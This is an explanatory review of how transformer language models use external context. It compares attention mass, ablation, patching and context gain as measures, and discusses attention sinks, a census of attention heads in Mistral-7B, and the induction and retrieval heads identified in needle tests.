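# How language models use external context: spread across layers and tokens, or concentrated in a few attention heads

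## How context reaches a token, and three ways to measure its use

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token at every step. Two kinds of information shape those probabilities. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from its weights alone. For example, most models correctly complete "The capital of France is" with no other text before it. External context is text available to the model while it runs, such as an instruction, a document fetched by a search system, or the earlier pages of a novel it is continuing. Researchers want to know where in the network external context has its effect. A few components might retrieve the relevant part for the rest to use, or nearly every component might use a little of the context directly. Published results support both possibilities, partly because the studies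 measured different things and called them by the same name.

The word "context" also covers two different situations. A retrieved document usually contains a fact that the question asks for, and the answer may depend on one phrase. The earlier pages of a novel establish names, tense, who is in the room and how the narrator talks, and many of these details may each have a small influence on a given token. A model may not treat the two alike, so results about retrieving facts from documents may not apply to reading a story.

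### Layers, heads and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a transformer as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3) then works on that vector. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both read the current vector, compute something from it and add the result back in. The running vector at a token's position is the residual stream. In the notation of a survey by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, slightly simplified, one layer does this to the vector x at one position:

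x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of all attention heads in the layer)

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

FFN is the feed-forward network. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the current position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what it writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has up to tens of thousands of dimensions in large models, while a single head often works in 64 or 128, so two heads can easily write in directions that don't interfere with each other.

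The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers, which can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" but cannot use any token before "Barack". External context can therefore affect later tokens only through attention heads. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, and Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that is often used in this literature, has 1,024 in total.

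At position i, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream there. From the stream at every position j up to and including i, it computes a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) converts the scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, passed through an output matrix W:

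oᵢ = W · Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

An attention head's queries and keys determine where it reads. Its values and output matrix determine what information it takes from those positions and how it writes that information into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. This causes much of the difficulty in studying how models use context, because attention weights are easy to plot but show only where the head reads.

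### Context at second hand

In any model with more than one layer, a token can use a document even if no head at that token attends to the document.

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The museum opens at nine", then a page of other text, then the question "When does the museum open?" In layer 5, a head at the word "museum" in the question attends to "nine" in the document and copies it into the residual stream at that position. In layer 12, a head at the final token attends to the same "museum" token and copies the information from there. The model answers "nine", even though the final token did not attend to the document at any layer.

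Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, argued that this mixing makes raw attention weights unreliable as explanations, because by the later layers a position holds information from many tokens besides its own. One of their remedies is attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes it, rollout halves every attention weight, adds one half to each token's weight on itself (to represent the residual stream carrying the old vector forward), multiplies the weights along each path between two tokens, and sums over paths. If "museum" gives "nine" a weight of 0.8 in one layer, and the final token gives "museum" a weight of 0.6 in the next, the path is worth 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, although the final token's direct weight on "nine" is zero in both layers. Abnar and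 Zuidema found that rollout agreed better than raw attention with importance scores from ablation and gradients. But rollout uses only attention weights and leaves out the content of the value vectors.

Some models depend on such relays by design. In *Mistral 7B* (2023), a token can attend to at most 4,096 tokens of the previous layer, so information can move forward by that much per layer. The paper puts the model's theoretical reach at about 131,000 tokens. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) counts one token fewer per layer. It also cautions that the architecture only makes the relay possible, and that experiments are needed to show whether a trained model sends anything useful this way and how much survives a long relay.

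Punctuation probably relays context to later tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation marks often gather information from the tokens before them, so a head that attends to a full stop may be receiving a summary of the sentence. Measuring attention to the document misses information relayed this way, some of which is counted as "local" attention instead.

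### Attention mass, and why sinks distort it

The simplest measure of context use is attention mass. For one head at one position it is the sum of the weights on the context tokens:

mass = Σ aᵢⱼ over all tokens j in the context

It lies between zero and one, and a single run of the model yields it for every head at once. As evidence it is weaker than it looks, because a large weight on a tiny vector moves almost nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write a token's share in the attention output as a product:

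contribution = attention weight × (length of value vector ÷ length of output) × cosine of the angle between them

The value vector here is taken after multiplication by the output matrix. The cosine is negative when a token's contribution points against the resulting output. To test which measure best identifies the tokens that matter, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by each one in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then set the value vectors of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens to zero at every layer and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Raw attention weights did worst, multiplying by vector length helped, and the full product did best. Earlier work also suggests that raw attention weights are a poor guide. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review experiments from 2019 in which researchers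 replaced learned attention patterns with very different ones and got the same predictions.

The largest single distortion is the attention sink. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when no earlier token has anything the head could use. Trained models put the spare weight on a token where it does little harm, usually the first. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which named the phenomenon, found that the 4,096th token of a text often gives more than half of its attention to the first token in every layer but the bottom two. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report a share of almost 80 percent for a typical prompt in Llama 405B.

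Sinks are close to universal. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. On ordinary text, they found 99 percent of heads in LLaMA3-8B above this threshold, 97 percent in Mistral-7B and 77 percent in the older GPT2-XL. With random tokens, the figure for LLaMA3-8B was still 91 percent, so the meaning of the first token is very unlikely to be the reason. The researchers also trained models of up to a billion parameters with a sigmoid in place of the softmax, so that the weights did not have to sum to one, and no sinks appeared.

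Barbero and colleagues examine a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise uses the marker that begins every text as a sink. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere. They argue that sinks also keep tokens from blending into one another over many layers. When they removed the marker, swapping "best" for "greatest" in the prompt changed the other tokens' representations much more.

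Studies of context use therefore usually leave the sink out. Otherwise, if the document began at the first token, every idle head would appear to attend heavily to the document. For this reason, Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, excludes about 60 percent of the raw attention from his census of Mistral-7B.

Excluding the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one seems the right default, but it can hide how little of a head's attention goes to the document. A head with 95 percent of its attention on the sink and 5 percent on the document shows a context share of 100 percent after rescaling, so the rescaled share means little without the raw share beside it.

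Excluding the sink also assumes that it contributes almost nothing to the output. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), defines sinks partly by a mismatch between the attention they receive and what they contribute. The assumption holds for some sinks but not others. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied models that take in images as well as text. In several model families, sinks within the image received 29 to 77 percent of the attention there but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the output vector's length, and deleting their contribution barely changed its direction. In Gemma-4, the same deletion changed the direction greatly. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found both kinds in a single image model. Some sinks had very short value vectors and switched a head off, while others had value vectors of ordinary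 length and gave every token the same update. The finding may not apply to language models because, unlike them, the models in this study attend in both directions.

For language models, Cunningham and Muça Cirone report an intermediate case. The first token's value vector points against those of the other tokens, so it damps the output when a head finds only weak matches. Attention to the first token therefore serves some function, but it hardly counts as reading the document. A sensible precaution is to treat a token as a sink only if it receives high attention and has a short value vector, which is the practical criterion *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* suggests.

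### Causal effect

Ablation means disabling a component to see what the model loses. For head h and a known correct answer:

effect of h = log p(answer), whole model − log p(answer), model with h disabled

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two common ways of disabling a head. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, which they consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for a network and may be a value that later layers have never received. Both methods remove everything the head contributes, which may include help with grammar as well as with finding museum hours.

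Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter takes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a document with the opening hour and the same document with the hour blanked out. She runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the other, replaces one component's output with the saved version, and checks whether the answer changes. Putting an activation from the blanked-out run into the intact run tests whether the component is necessary for the answer. Putting an intact activation into the blanked-out run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that passing one test does not imply passing the other.

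In a stricter sense, a set of heads is "sufficient" if the model can still do the task when an experimenter removes or replaces all the other heads. This test is much harder to pass than restoring one answer inside an otherwise working model.

Patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, which here would be components that handle the hour. A head that detects a question about opening times behaves identically in both runs, so patching misses it, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

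Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place these methods on the ladder of evidence that the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed. Observing a model's internals supports claims of association. Ablation and patching support claims about what a particular edit does on the prompts tested. Even a successful ablation, they write, does not establish that the function has a unique location. Attention mass supports only claims of association, but people often report it as if it showed a causal effect.

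### Context gain

The third measure ignores the inside of the network. Context gain compares the model's prediction of the actual next token with and without the distant text:

gain = log p(token | context, local text) − log p(token | local text)

If the model gives "nine" a probability of 0.90 with the document and 0.05 without it, the gain is ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.89 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The gain equals the drop in the token's surprisal, which is its negative log-probability. Misleading context can make the gain negative by lowering the token's probability.

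Two details of the definition can change a result. The length of the "local text" must be fixed, because a token that seems to depend on distant context when the model sees ten words of local text may not when it sees five hundred. The run without context must also process only the local text from the start. If the last token is merely blocked from attending to the document, it may still get information about the document from the tokens just before it, which could attend to the document themselves.

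Gain identifies which tokens depend on context, but not which heads are responsible. It can also be zero even when some heads read the document. For example, if the document states that the Louvre is in Paris, the model can predict "Paris" from its parametric knowledge without the document, but several heads may still have retrieved the word from it.

### How concentrated is concentrated?

Mass and causal effect each give one number per head. To compare "a few heads" with "most heads", we need a summary of how unevenly those numbers are distributed across heads. Two such summaries are useful.

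One measure is the smallest number of heads that together hold half the total, divided by the number of all heads. An even spread gives 50 percent. The attention that Oskin counted in Mistral-7B, with sinks left out, is moderately uneven, as 323 of the 1,024 heads, or about 32 percent, hold half of it.

The other is the effective number of heads. Divide each head's amount by the total, so that the shares p sum to one, and take the exponential of their entropy:

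effective number = exp(−Σ p log p)

The effective number is 10 when ten heads contribute equally and 1 when a single head contributes everything. If one head contributes 91 percent and the other nine contribute 1 percent each, the effective number is about 1.65. The half-total share is 10 percent, the same as if the first head contributed everything, so only the entropy-based measure reflects the nine small contributions. Neither measure works with negative amounts, which ablation produces when removing a head improves the answer. An analyst then has to drop the negative values or use their absolute values, and this choice can change the result.

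### Ten heads and a museum

The measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. A model with ten heads is given the museum prompt. At the final token, each head puts 10 percent of its attention on the document and the rest on a sink. Head 7 retrieves "nine" from the document, while the other heads retrieve information irrelevant to the question, such as that the passage is in English or concerns a building.

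Each of the ten heads has an equal share of the attention mass, so by that measure the effective number of heads is ten. Disabling the heads one at a time gives a different result. Without head 7, the probability of "nine" falls from 0.90 to 0.05, an effect of 2.89 nats, and disabling any other head leaves it unchanged, so the effective number is one. Both effective numbers are correct, and a paper could report either. Contribution weights may not resolve the difference, because they measure each head's part in the layer's output, and the other nine heads could write long vectors that have no effect on later layers. The context gain is 2.89 nats and would be the same whichever head did the copying.

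Suppose head 3 also copies "nine", and one copy is enough for the model to answer. Disabling either head 3 or head 7 alone changes nothing, because the other still copies the word, but disabling both lowers the probability to 0.05. An experimenter who disables one head at a time measures zero effect for all ten and may conclude that no head matters. She also can't compute a concentration, because the total effect is zero. Counting by mass gives ten heads, counting by single removal gives none, and counting by joint removal gives two. Testing all pairs would find both heads here in 45 runs, but the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B form 523,776 pairs, and more than two heads could be redundant.

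Heimersheim and Nanda treat this as an OR gate, and patching in the restoring direction works well here. Inserting head 3's output from the intact run into the run with the hour blanked out restores the answer, and so does inserting head 7's. Either head is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary, but at least one of them is. The result also depends on the choice of second prompt. If the altered document had said "ten" instead of leaving the hour blank, the unpatched head would have kept writing "ten" while the patched head wrote "nine", and the two could have tied. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves more generally, for an idealised model, that different quantities determine whether patching a component flips a decision and whether removing it does, and that neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions.

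Trained networks contain a messier version of the same thing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until an experimenter disables the head that normally does a job, and then usually take over only part of it. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution, so ablating a single head showed less than a third of its true effect. Weak effects scattered over many heads may therefore mean that many heads each do a little, or that a few heads do a lot and backup heads partly replace them when they are disabled.

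Heads that work in sequence cause the opposite error. In the relay described earlier, the layer-5 head brings "nine" from the document to the word "museum", and the layer-12 head brings it from there to the final token. Removing either head eliminates the whole context gain of 2.89 nats, so their separate effects add up to twice that gain. The layer-12 head also passes the restoring test by itself, although its attention mass on the document is zero, because its saved output already contains what the layer-5 head delivered.

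## Where attention weights go in a trained model

The most direct way to see where a model's attention goes is to run it on ordinary text and record every attention weight. Oskin did this for all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, recording the weights at 102,400 positions in 100 windows of 2,048 tokens. The text came from four novels in Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books.

### What the heads attend to in a novel

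At each position, Oskin sorted each head's attention into twelve categories by where it landed. Several depend only on distance: the current token, the token before it, and bands reaching 8, 16 and 64 tokens back. Others depend on a relation to the current token, such as the induction target, which is the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared. If the text contains "Miss Marsh" and the current token is a later "Miss", the induction target is "Marsh". Content words at least 65 tokens back have their own category. Function words at that distance fit none of the twelve, and Oskin reports attention to them as a remainder.

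He first excluded attention sinks, which he defined broadly as the marker at the start of the text, the first 64 positions of each window, every newline, and any token that received more than 5 percent of its window's attention. The table gives the remaining shares as he reports them and as shares of all attention, which are his figures multiplied by 0.402.

| Where the attention lands | Share without sinks | Share of all attention |
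|---|---|---|
| Sinks | – | 59.8% |
| The current token | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| The previous token | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| 9 to 64 tokens back | 19.1% | 7.7% |
| Content words, 65 or more back | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Function words, 65 or more back | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Earlier matches for the current token, and their neighbours | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, quotes and brackets | 5.8% | 2.3% |

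About half of the non-sink attention goes to tokens within 64 positions. At the thousandth token of a window, an even spread would put only 6 or 7 percent there, so attention is strongly concentrated on nearby text. Distant content words get 18.4 percent in total, but there are hundreds of them, so a typical one gets very little.

The attention weights show almost no division between early layers handling nearby grammar and later layers handling the distant plot. In every group of layers, local attention makes up 48 to 57 percent of the non-sink total, and distant content words receive 18 to 19 percent. The share for distant function words varies more, from 13 to 22 percent. The share for sinks varies most, with 84 percent of the raw attention at layer 2 and 35 to 39 percent at layers 0 and 13.

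The broad definition of a sink may count some real reading as sink attention. Oskin found that the first newline's residual-stream vector at layer 2 is 712 times as long as the median token's, which is typical of a sink. Later newlines have vectors of ordinary length, but he excluded them too. The 5 percent rule could also exclude a character's name if enough heads attended to it. However, some of his evidence suggests that attention to sinks serves a different purpose from reading. At layers 0 and 8, the only ones he tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens harmed the model's predictions more than setting the head's output to zero.

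Heads rarely put nearly all their attention on the sinks. The median head gives them 90 percent or more of its attention at 3.8 percent of positions. Heads usually split their attention between the sinks and a mix of other tokens.

Heads mix several kinds of attention, which makes it hard to call any of them a specialist. The largest category of non-sink attention is distant content words for 490 of the 1,024 heads, the previous token for 214, and tokens 17 to 64 positions back for 208. But in the median head, the largest category holds only 23 percent of non-sink attention. These rankings also depend on Oskin's categories, which split local attention into five but put all distant content words into one. When he merged the twelve categories into four families, 191 heads were almost purely local, and 674, about two thirds, mixed local attention with attention to distant content and function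 words.

### Why attention mass cannot pick out a few heads

Oskin also ranked the heads by how much non-sink attention each one holds. He reports that the top 323 heads hold half of it, the top 619 hold 80 percent, and the top 860 hold 95 percent. If all heads held equal amounts, the numbers would be 512, 819 and 973. Non-sink attention is therefore spread somewhat unevenly, but it is far from concentrated in a few heads.

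This measure largely forces that result, though. A head's weights sum to one at each position, so no head can contribute more than one unit of attention there. Together the 1,024 heads place about 412 units outside the sinks (1,024 × 0.402). Half of that is 206 units, which takes at least 206 heads even if they place no attention on the sinks. Oskin's figure of 323 lies between that minimum and the 512 heads that an even spread would require.

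The ranking also does not distinguish nearby from distant attention. A head that avoids the sinks ranks high whether it attends to the previous word or to a scene several pages earlier. The steady 18 to 19 percent in every group of layers and the 674 mixed heads are better evidence that attention to distant text is widespread.

### Thirteen heads whose attention predicts the next word

Attention to a distant word may not help prediction, so Oskin tried to find out which heads attend to something that helps predict the next token. He turned attention into a copying rule. If the current token is "the", the rule finds the earlier "the" that a chosen group of heads attends to, and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. Oskin added this rule to a fixed forecaster that uses only the words, and measured how much more often the combination matched Mistral-7B's top prediction. The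 score therefore measures agreement with the model's prediction, which may differ from what the novelist wrote.

He selected the 16 best heads on half of the novels, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The two selections shared 13 heads, all in layers 15 to 22 of the model's 32 (numbered from 0). He calls them reader heads.

The rule made a prediction at 20 percent of positions in one test direction and 10 percent in the other, and those predictions were right 47 and 62 percent of the time. It raised agreement with the model by 1.56 and 1.60 percentage points, or about 3,700 positions in each direction. The gain is small because the forecaster already got most of the easy cases right. The rule's predictions were correct at about 9 and 6 percent of all positions, but only about 1.6 percent were new.

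Several rules that choose the earlier occurrence without using attention did worse. Taking the most recent occurrence added 0.59 and 0.74 points, and the best text-only rule added 0.96. The study's clearest sign of concentration is that pooling the attention of all 1,024 heads added only 0.77 and 0.38 points, apparently because most heads dilute the useful signal.

Oskin also looked at cases where the reader heads were right and a rule based on the longest matching phrase was wrong. In about four fifths of them, the words before the chosen occurrence had nothing in common with the words before the current token. In one example, the heads completed "said the" with "sergeant", from a line hundreds of tokens earlier in which someone speaks "to the sergeant". The heads seem to use the scene or the person as well as the wording. But the phrase-matching rule failed on all these cases, which almost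 guarantees little overlap in wording, and Oskin didn't measure how common occurrences with so little overlap are among all the candidates.

The 13 heads may not be the only ones that use distant context, for two reasons. First, the copying rule counts only heads whose attention lands near a word that the model then repeats, so it would miss a head that tracks the tense of the narration or the fact that two characters are quarrelling. Second, sensitivity to repetition is much more common than the count of 13 suggests. Oskin found 107 heads that attend to a standard induction target at least three times as strongly as to other tokens at the same distance, and in 101 of them the preference grows as the repeated phrase gets longer.

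He did not disable any of the reader heads, so it is unknown how much the model depends on them. The census also covers only one model and one genre, and its shares depend on the window length. In a 2,048-token window, "distant" often means the previous page. In the cases where the reader heads beat the phrase-matching rule, the median distance to the chosen occurrence was 72 tokens in one direction and 127 in the other.

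### Finding a passage by its word or by its description

For longer distances, Oskin used a needle test, which measures answers instead of attention weights. In a long document, he hid a seven-digit code attached to a particular word, along with three decoy codes in the same format. His question asked for the code either by using that word or by describing the thing without sharing any content word with the passage, roughly like asking about "the pet" when the passage says "the cat".

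The table shows how often each model gave the right code. Long range means 32,000 tokens for Mistral-7B and 128,000 for the two Llama models.

| Model | Description, 1,000 tokens back | Description, 3,000 back | Description, 5,000 back | Description, long range | Exact word, long range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 72% | 63% | 7% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 60% | 44% | 9% | 94% |
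| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 98% | 84% | 0% | 94% |

Most of the cells are based on 81 or 82 questions, but the exact-word figure for Llama-3.1-8B is based on 16. The largest model answered 75 percent of the described questions at 20,000 tokens and none at 128,000. Larger models seem to handle descriptions in longer contexts, but only up to a limit. All three models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

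The models could usually work out what the description referred to, and once they had written the right word, they could find the passage. When Oskin asked Mistral-7B to name the described thing before giving the code, its score at 32,000 tokens rose from 9 to 56 out of 81. Llama-3.1-8B's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 13 to 61.

These results shouldn't be applied to the census, where "distant" starts at 65 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, descriptions still worked about nine times in ten or better, so the heads that attend to distant content words in a novel may well be matching on meaning. The layers involved link the two experiments. When Oskin's models retrieved a code from 128,000 tokens back, attention to the distant text peaked at layer 15, where the reader heads begin. He didn't check whether the same heads were responsible.

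A further experiment shows why measuring attention only at the answer can mislead. Oskin hid the passage from part of the question, so that only later tokens could attend to it. When Mistral-7B could attend to the passage from the question's key word onwards, it gave the right code in 8 of 8 trials with decoys and 16 of 16 without. When only the position that predicts the first digit could attend to the passage, the model gave the right code in 2 of 8 trials with decoys and 8 of 16 without. The model draws much of what it needs from the passage several tokens before the answer, as in the museum example.

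### Counting only the passage that holds the answer

A much smaller group of heads appears when researchers count attention to one relevant passage. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. For each head they computed a contextual score, the attention mass on that one document averaged over the tokens of the model's response:

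score = (1/|R|) · Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

Here i runs over the |R| tokens of the response and j over the tokens of the relevant document. Zhu and colleagues then averaged the score over the dataset. Of the model's 672 heads, only 2 scored above 0.2, 37 above 0.1 and 113 above 0.05. Most of the 37 are in layers 8 to 18 of 28. They call the top-scoring heads contextual heads.

The highest score, 0.209, belongs to a head in layer 13. This score counts attention to only one of the 20 supplied documents. The head gives another 0.516 of its attention to the other 19, so its score would be 0.725 if context were defined as all 20 documents.

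The thresholds make the choice matter even more. A head that divided all of its attention equally among the 20 documents would score 0.05 on the relevant one and miss every threshold, even though it attended only to context. A high contextual score requires a head to distinguish the relevant document from the rest. The layer-13 head does this fairly well, giving the relevant document almost eight times as much attention as an average irrelevant one.

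Oskin could not have applied the same test to his novels, because no passage in them is marked as the one that matters. He counted every distant content word, useful or not, and so found distant reading in most heads. I think the two results are compatible, because many heads can attend across the context while few of them focus on the part that answers a question. The studies also used different models and texts and treated sinks differently, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

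The attention that contextual heads give to the relevant document is associated with whether the model answers correctly. On questions the model could answer from the relevant document alone, the layer-13 head gave that document 0.290 of its attention when the model also answered correctly with all 20 documents, and 0.106 when it failed. This is only an association, so Zhu and colleagues also changed the attention weights. When they raised the attention that the top 20 heads gave to the relevant document, accuracy rose from 59 percent to as much as 91.6 percent. When they lowered it, accuracy fell to as little as 32.0 percent, close to the 27.6 percent the model scored without the relevant document. Raising attention in fewer than 20 randomly chosen heads improved accuracy by less than 0.3 percent.

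Twenty heads, or 3 percent of the total, can therefore largely determine whether the document affects the answer. The improvement is less impressive because the experimenters supplied a label for the relevant document, which the model normally has to identify on its own. A version that needed no such label at run time raised accuracy only to 67.1 percent. Only 5 of the top 20 contextual heads are also among the top 20 retrieval heads, which other researchers identify by their copying.

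### Attention without information

A head can attend to the right passage and still retrieve nothing useful, so attention weights alone don't show whether retrieval succeeded. Oskin showed this by keeping a distant passage's keys but replacing its value vectors with ones he computed outside the model. Between 70 and 99 percent of the attention to distant text still went to the right passage, but the model recovered the code in none of 16 trials.

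In an unmodified model, the mismatch between attention weights and contributions to the output is milder but still large. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token in Llama-3.1-8B receives 70.8 percent of the attention on average but makes 14.2 percent of the contribution to the output. Across all tokens, attention weights account for 5.5 percent of the variance in contributions. Leaving out the first token, which is the main attention sink, raises this to 44.9 percent. Most of the remaining variance depends on direction, since multiplying each weight by the cosine between the value vector and the output accounts for 83.4 percent.

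The same correction changes how concentrated a head's reading appears to be. Without the first token, the average entropy of the attention weights corresponds to an effective number of about 14 tokens, compared with about 10 for the contributions. With the first token included, the effective numbers are about 3 for the attention weights and 6 for the contributions. Attention weights can thus make reading look too spread out when the sink is excluded and too concentrated when it is included.

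Attention weights probably need the largest correction for function words. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, studied BERT, an older model that reads in both directions and fills in missing words. They found almost no relation between how common a word is and how much attention it gets (a rank correlation of 0.06). But common words had much shorter value vectors after the output matrix (a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and its vector's length), so they contributed less to the output for the same amount of attention.

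If Mistral-7B does something similar, the near tie in the census between distant content words and distant function words is misleading, and the content words supply more of what the heads write. Oskin's own test also suggests this. A copying rule built on the heads that attend most to distant function words added only 0.14 and 0.06 points. He concludes that these words carry nothing the model reads, but the test doesn't establish that, because a rule that copies words can't detect the summaries that punctuation may carry.

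Attention weights contain usable information about causal effect, provided one knows which heads to rely on. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tried to predict how much a model's response would change if they removed a given part of the context. Averaging the attention weights of all heads predicted this poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. They then learned a coefficient for each head from examples in which they had removed parts of the context. The weighted sum predicted the change about as well as a method that repeats the removals for every new text, and the coefficients still worked when the training examples came from a different dataset.

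This success is a little surprising, because removing a sentence also removes any information that other tokens would have relayed from it, while the method uses only direct attention from the response. Perhaps the sentences that influence the response through other tokens also tend to receive direct attention. The weights alone did not show which heads to trust, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned this from 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which took about 64,000 runs of the model.

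## Finding heads that fetch from context, and removing them

If a few heads fetch most of what a model takes from its context, disabling them should ruin its answers, while disabling the same number of other heads should do little harm. Researchers have run this comparison many times since 2022 and have usually found this result when the test required one fact or one repeated phrase. But the studies use different scores to pick the heads, and which heads they find depends largely on the score.

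### Induction heads

The earliest well-understood case is simple copying. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied heads that copy the induction target, which is the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared.

This takes two heads in different layers. When a text contains "Miss Marsh" and later "Miss" again, an early-layer head at "Marsh" attends to the previous token and records in the residual stream that it was "Miss". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Miss" computes a query that matches this record, so it attends to "Marsh", copies it, and raises its probability as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token earlier and raises that token's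 score.

A one-layer model cannot do this because it has no earlier head to record the previous token. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each token's key also contained part of the previous token's key, which makes the first head unnecessary. One-layer models then became much better at using earlier text, and deeper models learned to use it sooner in training.

The measure of context use was how much the model's average surprisal fell between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. It fell by about 0.4 nats. Unlike context gain, this measure compares different tokens.

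In small models made only of attention layers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all of this improvement. In small models that also have feed-forward layers, the ablations showed that induction heads contribute to it but only suggested that they contribute most of it. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models, the largest of which has 13 billion parameters. For those models, they relied mainly on evidence that induction heads form at the same point in training that the use of context suddenly improves. They acknowledge that something else, such as a general ability to combine the work of several layers, could appear at that point and cause both changes.

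Later experiments removed induction heads from somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used artificial token sequences that a model can predict only by learning their structure in context. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it also used the context. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

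*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Bansal and colleagues pruned heads, starting with those that had the lowest copying scores. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed, which suggests that nearly every head can copy to some degree. This doesn't contradict the ablations that point to a small group of heads, because a head that can copy is useful only if it also attends to the right token.

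### Retrieval heads and the needle test

An induction head finds its target through a repeated token. To answer a question about a long document, a model has to find the relevant passage. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used needle tests to search for heads that do this. One needle was the claim that eating a sandwich in Dolores Park is the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. They checked that the model could not answer the question about it from its parametric knowledge.

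Their retrieval score counts how often a head copies. At each token the model writes, they look at the one position to which the head gives its largest attention weight. The head gets credit if that position lies inside the needle and holds the very token the model is writing. Then:

score = needle tokens the head copied ÷ all needle tokens

Suppose the needle is "The museum opens at nine", which is five tokens long, and the model repeats it in full. One head puts its largest weight on "museum", "opens" and "nine" as the model writes those words, and on the first token of the document at the other two steps. It scores 3/5, or 0.6. A second head puts 45 percent of its attention on the right word at every step, but it scores zero because it puts 50 percent on the first token. Since sinks take so much of the attention, a fair number of heads could be like the second one.

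Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Between 45 and 73 percent of heads scored exactly zero, and about 3 to 6 percent passed the threshold. Their headline figure is "less than 5%", and they give the same figure for a much stricter threshold of 0.5. They found this pattern in four model families, in models with 6 billion to 34 billion parameters.

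The percentage of heads that are retrieval heads depends partly on how a designer divides each layer into heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models that differ only in whether they have many narrow heads or fewer wide ones. The models with fewer heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others, so retrieval heads made up a larger share of their total.

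Further training mostly leaves the retrieval heads where they were. When developers trained a base model further for longer texts or for chat, or expanded it into a mixture of experts (a model that uses only some of its feed-forward networks for each token), the scores of its heads correlated above 0.8 with those in the base model. This means that training on short texts already produces the heads that later retrieve from long ones. The correlation between unrelated model families was below 0.1, but this is weak evidence that their heads differ, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary and there is no reason to expect head 7 in one model to match head 7 in another.

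### What models lose without them

Wu and colleagues then disabled the top-scoring heads and tested the models on new needles. With 50 heads disabled, about 5 percent of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling random heads did much less damage.

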